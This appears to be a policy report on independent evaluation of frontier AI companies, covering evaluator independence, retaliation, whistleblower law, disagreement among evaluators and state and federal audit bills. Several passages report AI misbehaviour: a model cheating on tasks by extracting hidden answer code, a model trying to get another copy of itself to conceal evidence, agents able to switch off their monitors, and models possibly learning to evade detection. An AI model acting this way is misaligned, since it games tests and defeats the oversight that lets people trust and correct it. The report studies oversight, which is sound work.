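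The technical promise is harder to keep, because researchers and criminals can send the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggest that impartial reviewers could approve researchers in advance or, at a minimum, review suspensions that seem unfair. Outside reviewers matter because Meta and Anthropic, at the time, reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a security researcher had acted in good faith, which would have let a company judge researchers whose work embarrassed it.

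Cohere, a smaller AI company, allowed deliberate stress tests and adversarial attacks, but made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI went further than most companies. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, it extended its legal safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". About six months later, it sent users the warnings about its o1 model, so a promise not to sue evidently doesn't stop a company from threatening someone's account.

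Anthropic and OpenAI have since offered bounties of up to $25,000 to people who can defeat their safeguards on subjects such as biological weapons. These programs are useful, but they mostly protect people the company has accepted to work on questions it has chosen.

Legal protection for evaluators is still incomplete. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption to Section 1201 for research on AI bias and trustworthiness, largely because it thought that terms of service and account bans hindered researchers more than copyright law did. That month, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told a workshop that laws protecting security testing needed to cover harms such as bias and toxic output too. He also said that real examples of abandoned research would help persuade lawmakers, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third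 Party Evaluations* (2024). Such examples are hard to collect because researchers who drop a project out of fear seldom announce it.

A safe harbor would also help embedded evaluators. If a company ended its arrangement with METR, METR would lose access to the internal records but could keep testing the public models without fear of having its accounts suspended.

### Whom whistleblower laws protect

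Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report wrongdoing by their own employer. An independent evaluator's staff do not work for the AI developer they evaluate, so most of these laws protect them poorly.

| Law | The AI company's own staff | Staff of an outside evaluator | Does it cover the evaluator's loss of work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | No | No |
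| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025 | Current and former employees | Individual contractors; unclear for employees of an evaluation organization | Probably not |
| EU whistleblower directive | Yes | Yes, including people who work for contractors and suppliers | Yes, in some cases |

An earlier version of SB 53 protected contractors and unpaid advisers as well as employees, but legislators narrowed it. The final law protects an employee who reports a reasonable belief that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

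But SB 53 protects reports only if they go to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, or colleagues with the power to investigate. An engineer who took a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR would therefore have to look for protection elsewhere, even though companies bring in evaluators partly to hear such concerns. After OpenAI dismissed him, Mikita Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared their personal phones would be searched for messages to third parties, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Legislators could easily fix this by also protecting reports to evaluators the company has brought in.

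The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with sponsors from both parties, would cover more people, including individual contractors, and more kinds of danger. It would protect reports about a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. But it would protect only reports to officials, Congress and people inside the company, so it has much the same gap as SB 53 for an employee who speaks to METR.

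US securities law already gives evaluators' staff some protection. The SEC forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting a possible securities violation to it. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court also ruled that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protection extends to employees of a listed company's private contractors, though in that case the contractor itself had allegedly retaliated. An analyst might therefore be able to sue an evaluator that fired them for reporting fraud at a listed AI company, but the ruling wouldn't help the evaluator regain access if the AI company dropped it.

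EU law offers the most protection. Its whistleblower directive covers the self-employed, people who work for contractors, and organizations connected with the person who made the report. It counts blacklisting, loss of business and early cancellation of a service contract as forms of retaliation. Once people show that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the company must prove that it acted on other, justified grounds. The EU's AI Act is scheduled to extend these protections to reports of violations of the act itself from August 2026.

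A report to the authorities still has to concern a breach of EU law, and a model lying to its users isn't necessarily one. People who publish what they know are protected only in limited circumstances, such as when they have already told the authorities and nothing happened, or when the danger is imminent. An American evaluator that lost its access to an office in San Francisco might also struggle to find a European court willing to hear the case.

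### An evaluator reports a fault and isn't invited back

Suppose a small nonprofit spends six months inside an AI company and reports that the company's agents can switch off the system that monitors them. The company thanks the team, fixes the fault, asks for a few minor redactions and lets the contract expire. It later names three other evaluators for the following year.

The company hasn't broken its contract, sued anyone or made a threat. It can also give good reasons for the change, such as wanting a new perspective or having more urgent questions about biology. It could even point out that the Minimum Conditions letter calls for a range of evaluators. Some of this might be true. The manager who drew up the list might believe all of it and still have found the nonprofit's last visit unpleasant.

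An outsider could conclude little from seeing a company drop an evaluator who criticized it. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary company drops 30% of its evaluators each year for innocent reasons, while a vindictive one drops 60% of those who embarrass it. An outsider who initially sees a 20% chance that a company is vindictive should raise that to about 33% after it drops one critical evaluator. Reaching almost 90% would take five such cases in a row, and OpenAI has only four embedded assessors.

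Apollo's pilot could also end unclearly. Researchers at Nightingale think the limits on Apollo's access could leave it without a definitive result, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If that happened and OpenAI didn't invite Apollo back, OpenAI could explain the decision by saying, truthfully, that the pilot had been inconclusive, even though its own limits were part of the cause.

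Most of the protections above wouldn't help in this case. The contract has ended, and a promise not to sue is irrelevant. A ban on coercion would help only if somebody had made a threat or written down the motive. The EU directive's reversed burden of proof is designed for situations like this, but it would apply only if the nonprofit had made a protected report about a breach of EU law.

A public notice would be required whether or not anyone could prove retaliation. A company parting with a nonprofit evaluator that had reported a serious fault would have to disclose that fact and give its reason, and the nonprofit could reply. Customers, journalists and the next evaluator would then know what to ask about. The notice wouldn't reinstate the nonprofit, but it would give the company a stronger reason not to drop a critic than it has now.

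The contract could also guarantee that the evaluator returns six months after every report to check whether the company has fixed the faults it found. The visit would have to follow favorable reports too, or evaluators would have a reason to exaggerate faults to get more work. A company that refused to let the evaluator back in would then be breaking the contract. OpenAI could probably still drop its planned follow-up with Transluce without breaking an agreement, because the details aren't final.

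A more ambitious solution is to prohibit renewal, so that a company can't threaten to withhold it. In Italy, an audit firm serves a major listed company for nine years and then can't be reappointed for at least four. Nine years would be far too long in AI, but a single term of two or three years might work. An evaluator would still care about its reputation with other AI companies, some of which might hesitate to hire one known for harsh reports. The alternative is to let a pooled fund or a public body, rather than the company, choose the evaluator.

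### When a company should be able to remove an evaluator

AI companies can fairly object that these rules would protect bad evaluators along with honest ones. Some evaluators will misread logs, miss obvious problems or talk too freely to a friend at a rival company. If an evaluator appears to be copying a model's weights, the company can't wait three weeks for an arbitrator.

If the contract treated access separately from money and publication, the company could suspend a person's access immediately on security grounds, giving its reasons in writing within two days. The evaluator's funding would continue, and any report it had already written would still come out on schedule, so the company couldn't delay a report by inventing a security problem. An arbitrator would then look at the evidence. If the accusation held up, the person would have to leave permanently. If it didn't, the company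 would restore the person's access and add the lost days to the term.

In most cases, the company should remove the individual and let the organization send someone else. The company would have grounds to end the whole arrangement if the evaluator's managers had known about a leak or done nothing to prevent one.

A confidential review would also help when outsiders can't assess an accusation. OpenAI, for example, hasn't published its evidence against the three researchers it dismissed. A company in a similar dispute with an evaluator might also have legitimate secrets to protect, and an arbitrator could see the evidence without making it public.

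Carelessness is harder to judge than theft, because companies and evaluators can honestly disagree about what counts as good work. Two specialists from other organizations could review a disputed method, though in such a small field they might be the evaluator's friends or competitors. The company can also publish a rebuttal, which is usually a better response to a weak report than ending the contract. If it still wants a different evaluator when the term ends, it could explain in its notice what was wrong with the work.

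However, a company with a weak evaluator on a three-year term would have a legitimate complaint. One solution is to let the board committee end the term halfway through if it explains why publicly. Strong protections could also make companies more cautious about whom they admit, since an evaluator who is hard to remove is a bigger risk. As long as admission is voluntary, evaluators would probably do best to ask first for the protections that burden companies least, such as the return visit and the public notice, and to press for long terms once a law requires companies to let evaluators in.

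## Why use several evaluators with different viewpoints?

Honest and well-funded evaluators can examine the same AI model and still reach different conclusions. One may use harder tests, treat an ambiguous result as a failure, or look for a harm that the others consider unimportant. If a company embeds only one evaluator, readers can't tell how much of that evaluator's report depends on such choices.

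In the second condition of its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to embed several organizations "across a range of priority risk areas", each with deep technical expertise. It also wants companies to allow and encourage evaluators to report how their conclusions differ from one another's and from company employees'.

These two requests don't fit together perfectly. If a company assigns biological weapons risks to SecureBio and deception to Apollo, it covers more risks, but the two organizations will rarely disagree because neither examines the other's question. OpenAI mostly divided work among its four assessors this way. Readers can learn how evaluators' conclusions differ only if at least two evaluators work on the same question, and the letter doesn't ask for that. It also leaves open who chooses the priority risk areas, so in practice the company probably will.

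### What "viewpoint" can mean

Different viewpoints can include different technical methods. One evaluator might give a model difficult tasks, another might read the logs of its everyday work, and another might study the activations inside it. Even if they had the same fears and political views, they could find different faults by using these methods.

"Viewpoint" can also mean beliefs about which harms matter most. METR worries mainly about highly capable AI systems escaping human control, while Joy Buolamwini studies harms that people already suffer, such as errors in face recognition. Evaluators with different priorities choose different tests, so their disagreement may show up only in which tests each one leaves out.

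Finally, evaluators can differ in political outlook. Conservatives and progressives may disagree about whether a model answers immigration questions fairly, or about how much risk justifies government intervention.

The letter names areas of expertise and areas of risk, which covers methods and priorities reasonably well, but it doesn't mention politics. This seems right for most of what embedded evaluators do, because whether an agent can switch off its monitor doesn't depend on the tester's politics. Politics matters more when evaluators judge political answers. A company called Forum AI (not the AI Evaluator Forum) recruits experts for that kind of work. Its *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* supports bipartisan representation but warns that a perfectly balanced head count can get in the way of finding people who can present opposing arguments fairly. The company also mixes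 professions. To judge answers about a disputed military strike, it would combine a former policymaker, an investigative journalist and an academic, because each would catch distortions that the others might miss. Forum AI sells access to such panels, but its advice is still sensible.

### Same data, different answers

There is good evidence that competent people can disagree even with identical data. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) recruited 61 analysts in 29 teams and asked them whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, Germany, France and Spain, and the 3,147 referees who had officiated their matches during their careers. Two people who didn't know the research question had rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

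Each team chose its own method, commented on the other teams' methods without seeing their results, and then had a chance to revise its work. The final results were odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The median estimate was 1.31, meaning that players with the darkest skin had 31% higher odds of getting a red card than those with the lightest. But the estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

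The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or height. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the spread in results. Peer ratings of the quality of each analysis didn't explain it either, so a reader couldn't have solved the problem by picking the best-rated team.

The full range overstates the disagreement. Of the 29 estimates, 24 fell between 1.02 and 1.48, and the highest was so imprecise that its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.11 to 78.66. The question was also vague enough that some teams could take it to mean whether darker-skinned players get more red cards overall, and others whether referees treat otherwise similar players differently. When sociologists later chose the question about unequal treatment and ran 486 reasonable versions of the analysis, the estimates clustered around 1.2 and 1.3.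 "Is this model safe enough to release?" is much vaguer than the red-card question, so AI evaluators should expect some of their disagreements to be about what the question means.

Differences in vocabulary can also cause trouble. At the 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI described, Casey Ellis of the security company Bugcrowd said that software researchers tend to talk about "security" where AI researchers talk about "safety". Another speaker distinguished the two, using "security" for protecting an AI system from the world and "safety" for protecting the world from the system.

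Rotem Botvinik-Nezer led a similar study of brain imaging, published in 2020. Her team scanned 108 people during a gambling task, according to the project's data description, *fMRI data of mixed gambles*. Seventy teams then used the scans to test nine hypotheses, as Lefort-Besnard, Nichols and Maumet (2025) explain in *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*. Each hypothesis was about whether a specific brain region showed significant activity.

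*The Failure of Blobology*, a critical commentary, reports that the teams largely agreed on some hypotheses, with 84% supporting one and only about 6% supporting some of the others. But on five of the nine, between 22% and 37% of teams said yes. If a third of the teams say yes, two teams picked at random will disagree about 45% of the time. The commentary reasonably attributes part of the disagreement to the yes-or-no format, since two teams with nearly the same measurements can land on opposite sides of a cutoff.

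Agreement is sometimes better than this. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* covers 38 submissions from researchers who measure brain activity with light. At least 80% of the groups agreed on five of the seven hypotheses about average responses.

### Does political outlook change the answer?

In another experiment, 73 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether immigration affects public support for social programs. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* reports that no two teams arrived at the same set of numbers. The organizers cataloged every decision the teams made, but could explain less than 2.6% of the variation in the numerical results. The teams' expertise, beliefs and attitudes explained little.

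In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalyzed this experiment and reached a different conclusion about the role of researchers' beliefs. They studied 158 researchers in 71 teams who had stated their position on immigration policy beforehand. Teams that favored immigration estimated that it had more positive effects on support for social programs, and teams that opposed it estimated more negative effects. In an earlier working paper, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, they also reported that peers gave lower scores to the methods of teams with strong views on either side.

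This finding may not hold. The preprint *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* reproduces the numbers but argues that the association depends on a coding error involving four teams whose results contradict the finding.

So the case for balancing AI evaluators by party is currently weak. If the rebuttal is right, political balance wouldn't change the estimates much. If Borjas and Breznau are right, a company that paired a committed partisan from each side might get two poor analyses. In both cases it would be better to have the evaluators write down their methods before they see any results.

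### Three answers from one evaluator

AI evaluation has its own example of how much a single choice can matter. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

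| What METR did with the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the interval in the middle row extends to more than five years of full-time work. Each approach has reasonable arguments for it. Cheating doesn't show that a model can do the task, but breaking into a hidden test also takes skill, and someone who worries about hacking may want to count it.

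METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It instead used other test scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors. Its overall conclusion therefore depended partly on evidence from the company, but not on the scoring.

Another evaluator might also have interpreted the misbehavior differently. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behavior, because this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse problems too. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This position is coherent, but a second evaluator could accept the same facts and still find the incidents alarming. METR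 had also chosen to focus on what the model could do rather than on its goals and conduct, because it thinks limited ability is the main thing preventing a catastrophe for now. An evaluator who doubted that would have run different tests.

It is hard to find a public case in which two outside evaluators reached opposite conclusions about the same model. This doesn't mean they would usually agree, because they mostly study different questions, and METR and Redwood worked together when they examined the same OpenAI systems. Disagreements between an evaluator and a company, such as METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report in May, are easier to find.

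### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Several evaluators are a better safeguard than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 30% chance of missing a serious fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If they think alike and miss exactly the same faults, the chance is still 30%.

The chance that all three evaluators miss a fault is probably somewhere between 2.7%, if their errors are independent, and 30%, if they always miss the same faults. If they all find or all miss each fault in one half of the faults, and their errors are independent for the other half, the chance is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2.7%, or about 16%.

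| Evaluators | Errors independent | Blind spot shared a quarter of the time | Shared half the time | Errors identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 10% | 16% | 30% |
| 10 | Under 0.001% | 7.5% | 15% | 30% |

If evaluators share a blind spot half the time, going from three evaluators to ten barely helps. A company would do better to choose three that share a blind spot only a quarter of the time. These percentages are made up, and nobody has measured how strongly AI evaluators' errors are correlated.

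Agreement among similar evaluators can also make weak evidence look strong. Lefort-Besnard and colleagues studied this problem in the brain-imaging data from 70 teams that had analyzed the same scans. A z-score measures how far a result is from what chance would produce. To combine independent studies, researchers often average their z-scores and multiply the average by the square root of the number of studies. If four evaluators each got a z-score of 1.5, which chance alone would exceed about 7% of the time, the combined score would be 3.0, which chance would exceed about 0.1% of the time. But if all four had run the same test on the same data, the last three results would add no evidence, and the correct combined score would still be 1.5. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 1.9. Lefort-Besnard and colleagues propose corrections for this correlation, including one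 that gives near-duplicate analyses less weight.

AI evaluators could share blind spots for several reasons. A model that recognizes tests may mislead every evaluator who tests it through an API. A company may show all its evaluators the same incomplete set of logs. Evaluators also increasingly use AI agents to read large amounts of evidence, as METR and Redwood did after the Hugging Face attack, and two teams that use the same model may miss the same clue. It would help to have one team test the model's behavior while a second team reads training records that the second team has selected itself. This would help more than hiring people from different universities, which wouldn't fix any of these problems.

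More evaluators also produce more false alarms. If three evaluators each have a 10% chance of reporting a serious fault that isn't there, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 27%. When only some evaluators object, a company should have to find out why the others didn't see the problem, but it shouldn't automatically have to cancel the release.

### Do the evaluators think too much alike?

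Critics such as Bak-Coleman have documented how often evaluators share funders and former employers. A related complaint is that many evaluators focus on catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control, and give less attention to discrimination, privacy or the effect of chatbots on children. If so, several organizations might still overlook much the same risks.

The list of people who signed the letter suggests that they are not a faction concerned only with future catastrophes. Besides Buolamwini, it includes Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, Mitch Prinstein, who co-directs a center on technology and brain development at the University of North Carolina, and Zachary Stein, who founded the AI Psychological Research Coalition. Transluce's work on mental health also addresses a present harm.

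But signing a letter doesn't give anyone access to an AI company. None of OpenAI's four November projects is about discrimination or children, and METR, the best-known evaluator at both OpenAI and Anthropic, focuses on catastrophic risk. The reply is therefore a better defense of the letter than of what the companies have done since.

Companies could reasonably give their few places for evaluators to people who study loss of control, who need unreleased models and training records. A researcher can often test a public model for racial bias from outside. However, some present harms are visible mainly in real conversations, as when a chatbot encourages a teenager's eating disorder over several weeks. The letter's access condition exempts customers' sensitive data, so a company could meet every condition and still withhold this evidence from evaluators. The company could instead share anonymized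 samples with users' consent, or run an evaluator's analysis on its own computers and release only the totals.

Companies have long known that a range of specialists helps with testing. At the 2024 workshop, Victoria Westerhoff, who led Microsoft's AI red team, said that diverse teams produce more diverse testing and that her team worked with outside experts on specific types of harm.

### What more evaluators would cost

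Using several evaluators would duplicate some work by design, and skilled evaluators are scarce. When METR repeats Apollo's tests, it has less time for new questions. Company engineers would also have to explain the same system several times. Evaluators could limit the extra work by overlapping only on the few questions that matter most to a release decision, as the researchers in Gujarat repeated only 20% of the pollution readings.

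Each additional evaluator is also another place secrets could leak from, so a company has to trust the security of every evaluator it works with. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its public infrastructure, according to its list of updates. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

A bigger danger is that the company will favor the friendliest evaluator. Suppose four honest evaluators estimate how often a monitoring system fails, and their estimates are normally distributed around the true figure. The lowest of the four will on average be about one standard deviation too low. A company that quotes only this estimate will mislead the public without anyone lying. To prevent this, the contracts could require a company that cites one evaluation of a model to link to all the others.

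Several viewpoints can also create false balance. If four evaluators find that a safeguard doesn't work and one disagrees, a company could truthfully announce that "experts are divided". The dissent shouldn't be suppressed, because the lone evaluator might be right, but readers need to know how many evaluators examined the question, what evidence each had, and whether the dissenter tested the safeguard or only read about it.

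### How to report disagreement

The letter asks companies to encourage evaluators to share their differences but doesn't describe how. Evaluators who examine the same question could proceed roughly as the soccer analysts did:

1. Before testing, they agree on the exact question and on how to score awkward cases such as cheating.
2. Each works alone and submits a conclusion, so that nobody simply follows the most famous organization.
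3. They read one another's methods and results and may change their minds, but the report includes both their original and their final conclusions.
4. For each remaining disagreement, they explain whether it comes from different evidence, different methods or a different judgment about acceptable risk.

Finding the cause of a disagreement can require this kind of comparison. The teams analyzing the soccer data had to examine one another's results before a team leader noticed that controlling for a player's league and club might explain why some teams had found no significant effect. Silberzahn and colleagues then asked the ten teams concerned to rerun their analyses without those controls.

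Evaluators should also publish numbers where they can. Two evaluators might both call a risk "low" when one means a 2% chance of serious harm and the other means 15%. If their results differ because of a scoring choice, they can publish the result under each scoring rule, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. A joint report could list its main claims and show which organizations supported, rejected or didn't examine each one. Otherwise readers may mistake an evaluator's silence for agreement.

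An evaluator can also publish its own response to a company's report, as METR does with Anthropic's. This works well for disagreements with the company as a whole, but less well when employees disagree with their managers. An employee who sides with an evaluator may not want the company to know, especially after the dismissals at OpenAI. The evaluator could report that "some members of the safety team" disagreed, but this may not conceal their identities if the team has only five people.

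Using several evaluators with different viewpoints won't work if the company can choose which conclusions are published. METR published its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation under an agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review was only for confidentiality, and METR didn't change its conclusions or tone. But if two evaluators had worked under the same terms and reached opposite conclusions, OpenAI could have approved the favorable report and blocked the other, and the public wouldn't have known that they disagreed.

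## What do laws and official agreements require?

As of December 2026, no American law in force requires frontier AI companies to undergo outside evaluation. Illinois will require yearly audits starting in 2028. California has passed two laws about who may act as an AI auditor or verifier, and members of Congress have proposed licensing verifiers nationally. The European Union can already send in experts it chooses.

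### California's two laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates an official title, "independent verification organization" (IVO), for evaluators that meet the state's criteria. AB 1405 regulates anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law.

The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria and the procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. Companies, nonprofits, universities and individuals can apply. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is independent of the company it assesses in both operations and management. An IVO may charge that company market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

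This is close to the Minimum Conditions letter's position on payment but looser than Anthropic's public standard, under which evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially either. An IVO that earned most of its income from OpenAI might still qualify in California if it could show that the money didn't affect its judgment.

The biggest limit of SB 813 is that no company has to hire an IVO, and IVOs have no right of access to companies' information. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding and governance, but not on what it found at any company. A company's most practical reason to hire an IVO may be to have an audit it can use in court. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

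Earlier versions of the bill would have created an AI Standards and Safety Commission and a separate kind of assessment against an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly's bill analysis, *SB 813*. The legislature dropped both, and the Senate then approved the final version by 37 votes to none.

AB 1405 has more force, but it applies to auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registration is closer to a public listing than a license, because auditors describe their own standards and the state doesn't approve their methods first. The agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors that break the rules, after giving them a chance to fix the problem.

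A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether Anthropic follows its published safety framework would probably count, since California's SB 53 requires such frameworks. Testing whether a model can help someone make a virus probably wouldn't count, so much of what evaluators do now may not be covered.

The conflict rules in AB 1405 are the most detailed in any of these texts, and they fill several gaps that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1:

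- An auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic would be hard to defend under this rule.
- An auditor may not evaluate its own work. Goodfire, which is helping OpenAI debug its training, could not later audit a training process it had helped design.
- Nobody may negotiate for a job with the company while taking part in the audit. The METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic would have had to stop the talks or leave the project.
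- Nobody may audit work for which they had material responsibility at the company in the previous 12 months.

Legislators weakened one rule by removing an earlier draft's ban on auditors taking a job at the company for 12 months after the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own independence rules instead of the law's, so large accounting firms can comply more easily than a small AI nonprofit can.

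AB 1405 does little for the public. The auditor gives its report to the company, and nobody has to publish it. The report must describe any material gaps in the auditor's access, but the law doesn't give the auditor a right to more access. The law protects an auditor's employees from retaliation when they report that the auditor is breaking the rules, but a company can still drop an auditor whose report it disliked.

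### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI companies when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, for the law firm Skadden). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the frontier AI laws in California and New York are nearly identical to Illinois's, except that they don't require these audits.

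Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duty begins on January 1, 2028. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that later crosses these thresholds has 90 days to comply.

The company chooses and pays the auditor. The state doesn't license auditors, so the auditor needs only "demonstrated competence", including experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The company can't make the fee depend on the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, Goodfire could audit OpenAI in Illinois but not Anthropic. It is less clear whether Accenture's sales partnership counts as a financial interest, because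 the act doesn't define the term.

Auditors get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. The company may require them to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are reasonable for model weights, but an auditor without notes would have trouble defending a disputed finding a year later.

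Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company makes the redactions itself and must describe and justify them. It can redact for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal reasons. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can ask to see the report, but the act lets the company redact their copy too. If a company uses the trade-secret exception too broadly, the officials responsible for noticing may therefore see no more of the report than the public does.

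The audit is also mostly about compliance. If a company's safety framework promises one fairly easy test a year and the company runs it, the auditor would have to report that the company had followed the framework, even if the auditor found the framework poor. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, so a good auditor could say more, but the act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the models are safe enough.

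Nothing in the audit section stops a company from replacing an auditor after a critical report. With yearly contracts, the auditor will face the same problem as Gujarat's auditors every 12 months, because a critical report could lose it the next contract.

### How a federal verifier would work

The FRONTIER Act would require a more demanding kind of evaluation. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House in July 2026 with four cosponsors, two from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session of Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

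The bill uses two kinds of outside reviewers. According to Policy Gradients, a Foundation for American Innovation publication that supports the bill, a compliance auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, much as in Illinois, while an IVO judges whether the framework would be good enough if followed.

The compliance audit would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need an IVO. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, cosponsor Scott Franklin said the bill covers "only the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models.

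The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as its sponsors introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets out the IVO system in roughly these steps:

1. An evaluator applies for a license from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It submits a plan that covers its tests, its staff, its subcontractors, how it will keep its methods current, and how it will tell companies to correct faults.
2. The Under Secretary grants the license only after finding that the plan is adequate and that the evaluator is independent of the whole AI industry, not just of the company it will assess.
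3. The company hires any licensed IVO it likes.
4. The IVO gets timely access, on request, to unredacted records, systems and staff. The company may impose security rules, but only narrow ones, and the IVO must report any material limits on its access.
5. The IVO judges whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The level is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh this risk.
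6. The IVO reports at least every six months and sends each report to the company and the government at the same time.

The simultaneous delivery in the last step limits a company's influence, because the company can't persuade an IVO to soften a draft after the government has it. The company could still argue about an earlier draft, since the bill doesn't prevent the IVO from showing it one.

The standard in the fifth step is much vaguer. Two honest IVOs could disagree widely about a new model's benefits and risks, and the one with the more favorable view would probably get more clients.

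Suppose an IVO reports on March 1 that a company's agents can switch off the system that monitors them. The company has until March 15 to tell the IVO what it will do about the problem. The IVO then has a week to state whether the company's plan is enough. By March 31, the company must send the IVO's opinion to the government and publish a redacted copy of the original report. Officials can read the full version, and if they think the company has redacted too much, the Under Secretary can review the redactions.

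A company that refuses access or misses these deadlines could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. But the bill's section on IVOs doesn't require the company to make the repairs the IVO recommends. The Under Secretary would have to specify in regulations when corrective action is mandatory. Until then, a company could respond on time that it plans to do very little, and the public could read the IVO's objection.

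The government would have a much stronger remedy if the danger were imminent. The IVO would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million per day.

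The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if the IVO misled the government about its plan, lost its independence, failed to keep up with the technology, or approved models that turned out not to be safe enough. An IVO could keep its license after such a failure if it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the company ignored. This gives IVOs a reason to document the faults they find, although it could also lead them to recommend every precaution they can think of.

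The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. Of all the provisions in these texts, this one is closest to the backchecks in Gujarat. The bill doesn't require such checks to be random or regular, so their effect would depend on how often the government ordered them. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, would report yearly on whether IVOs were independent.

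The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs weak protection against retaliation. They would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The immunity wouldn't cover a company's lawsuit over a leaked document or an unflattering report, and nothing stops a company from switching to a friendlier IVO. A June draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had grouped independent verification with whistleblower protections, but none of the FRONTIER Act's nine sections is about whistleblowers.

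Even if Congress passed the bill quickly, companies wouldn't need an IVO for some time. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the requirement would begin a year after the first IVO able to take on a client got its license. The compliance audits would start a year after the bill became law.

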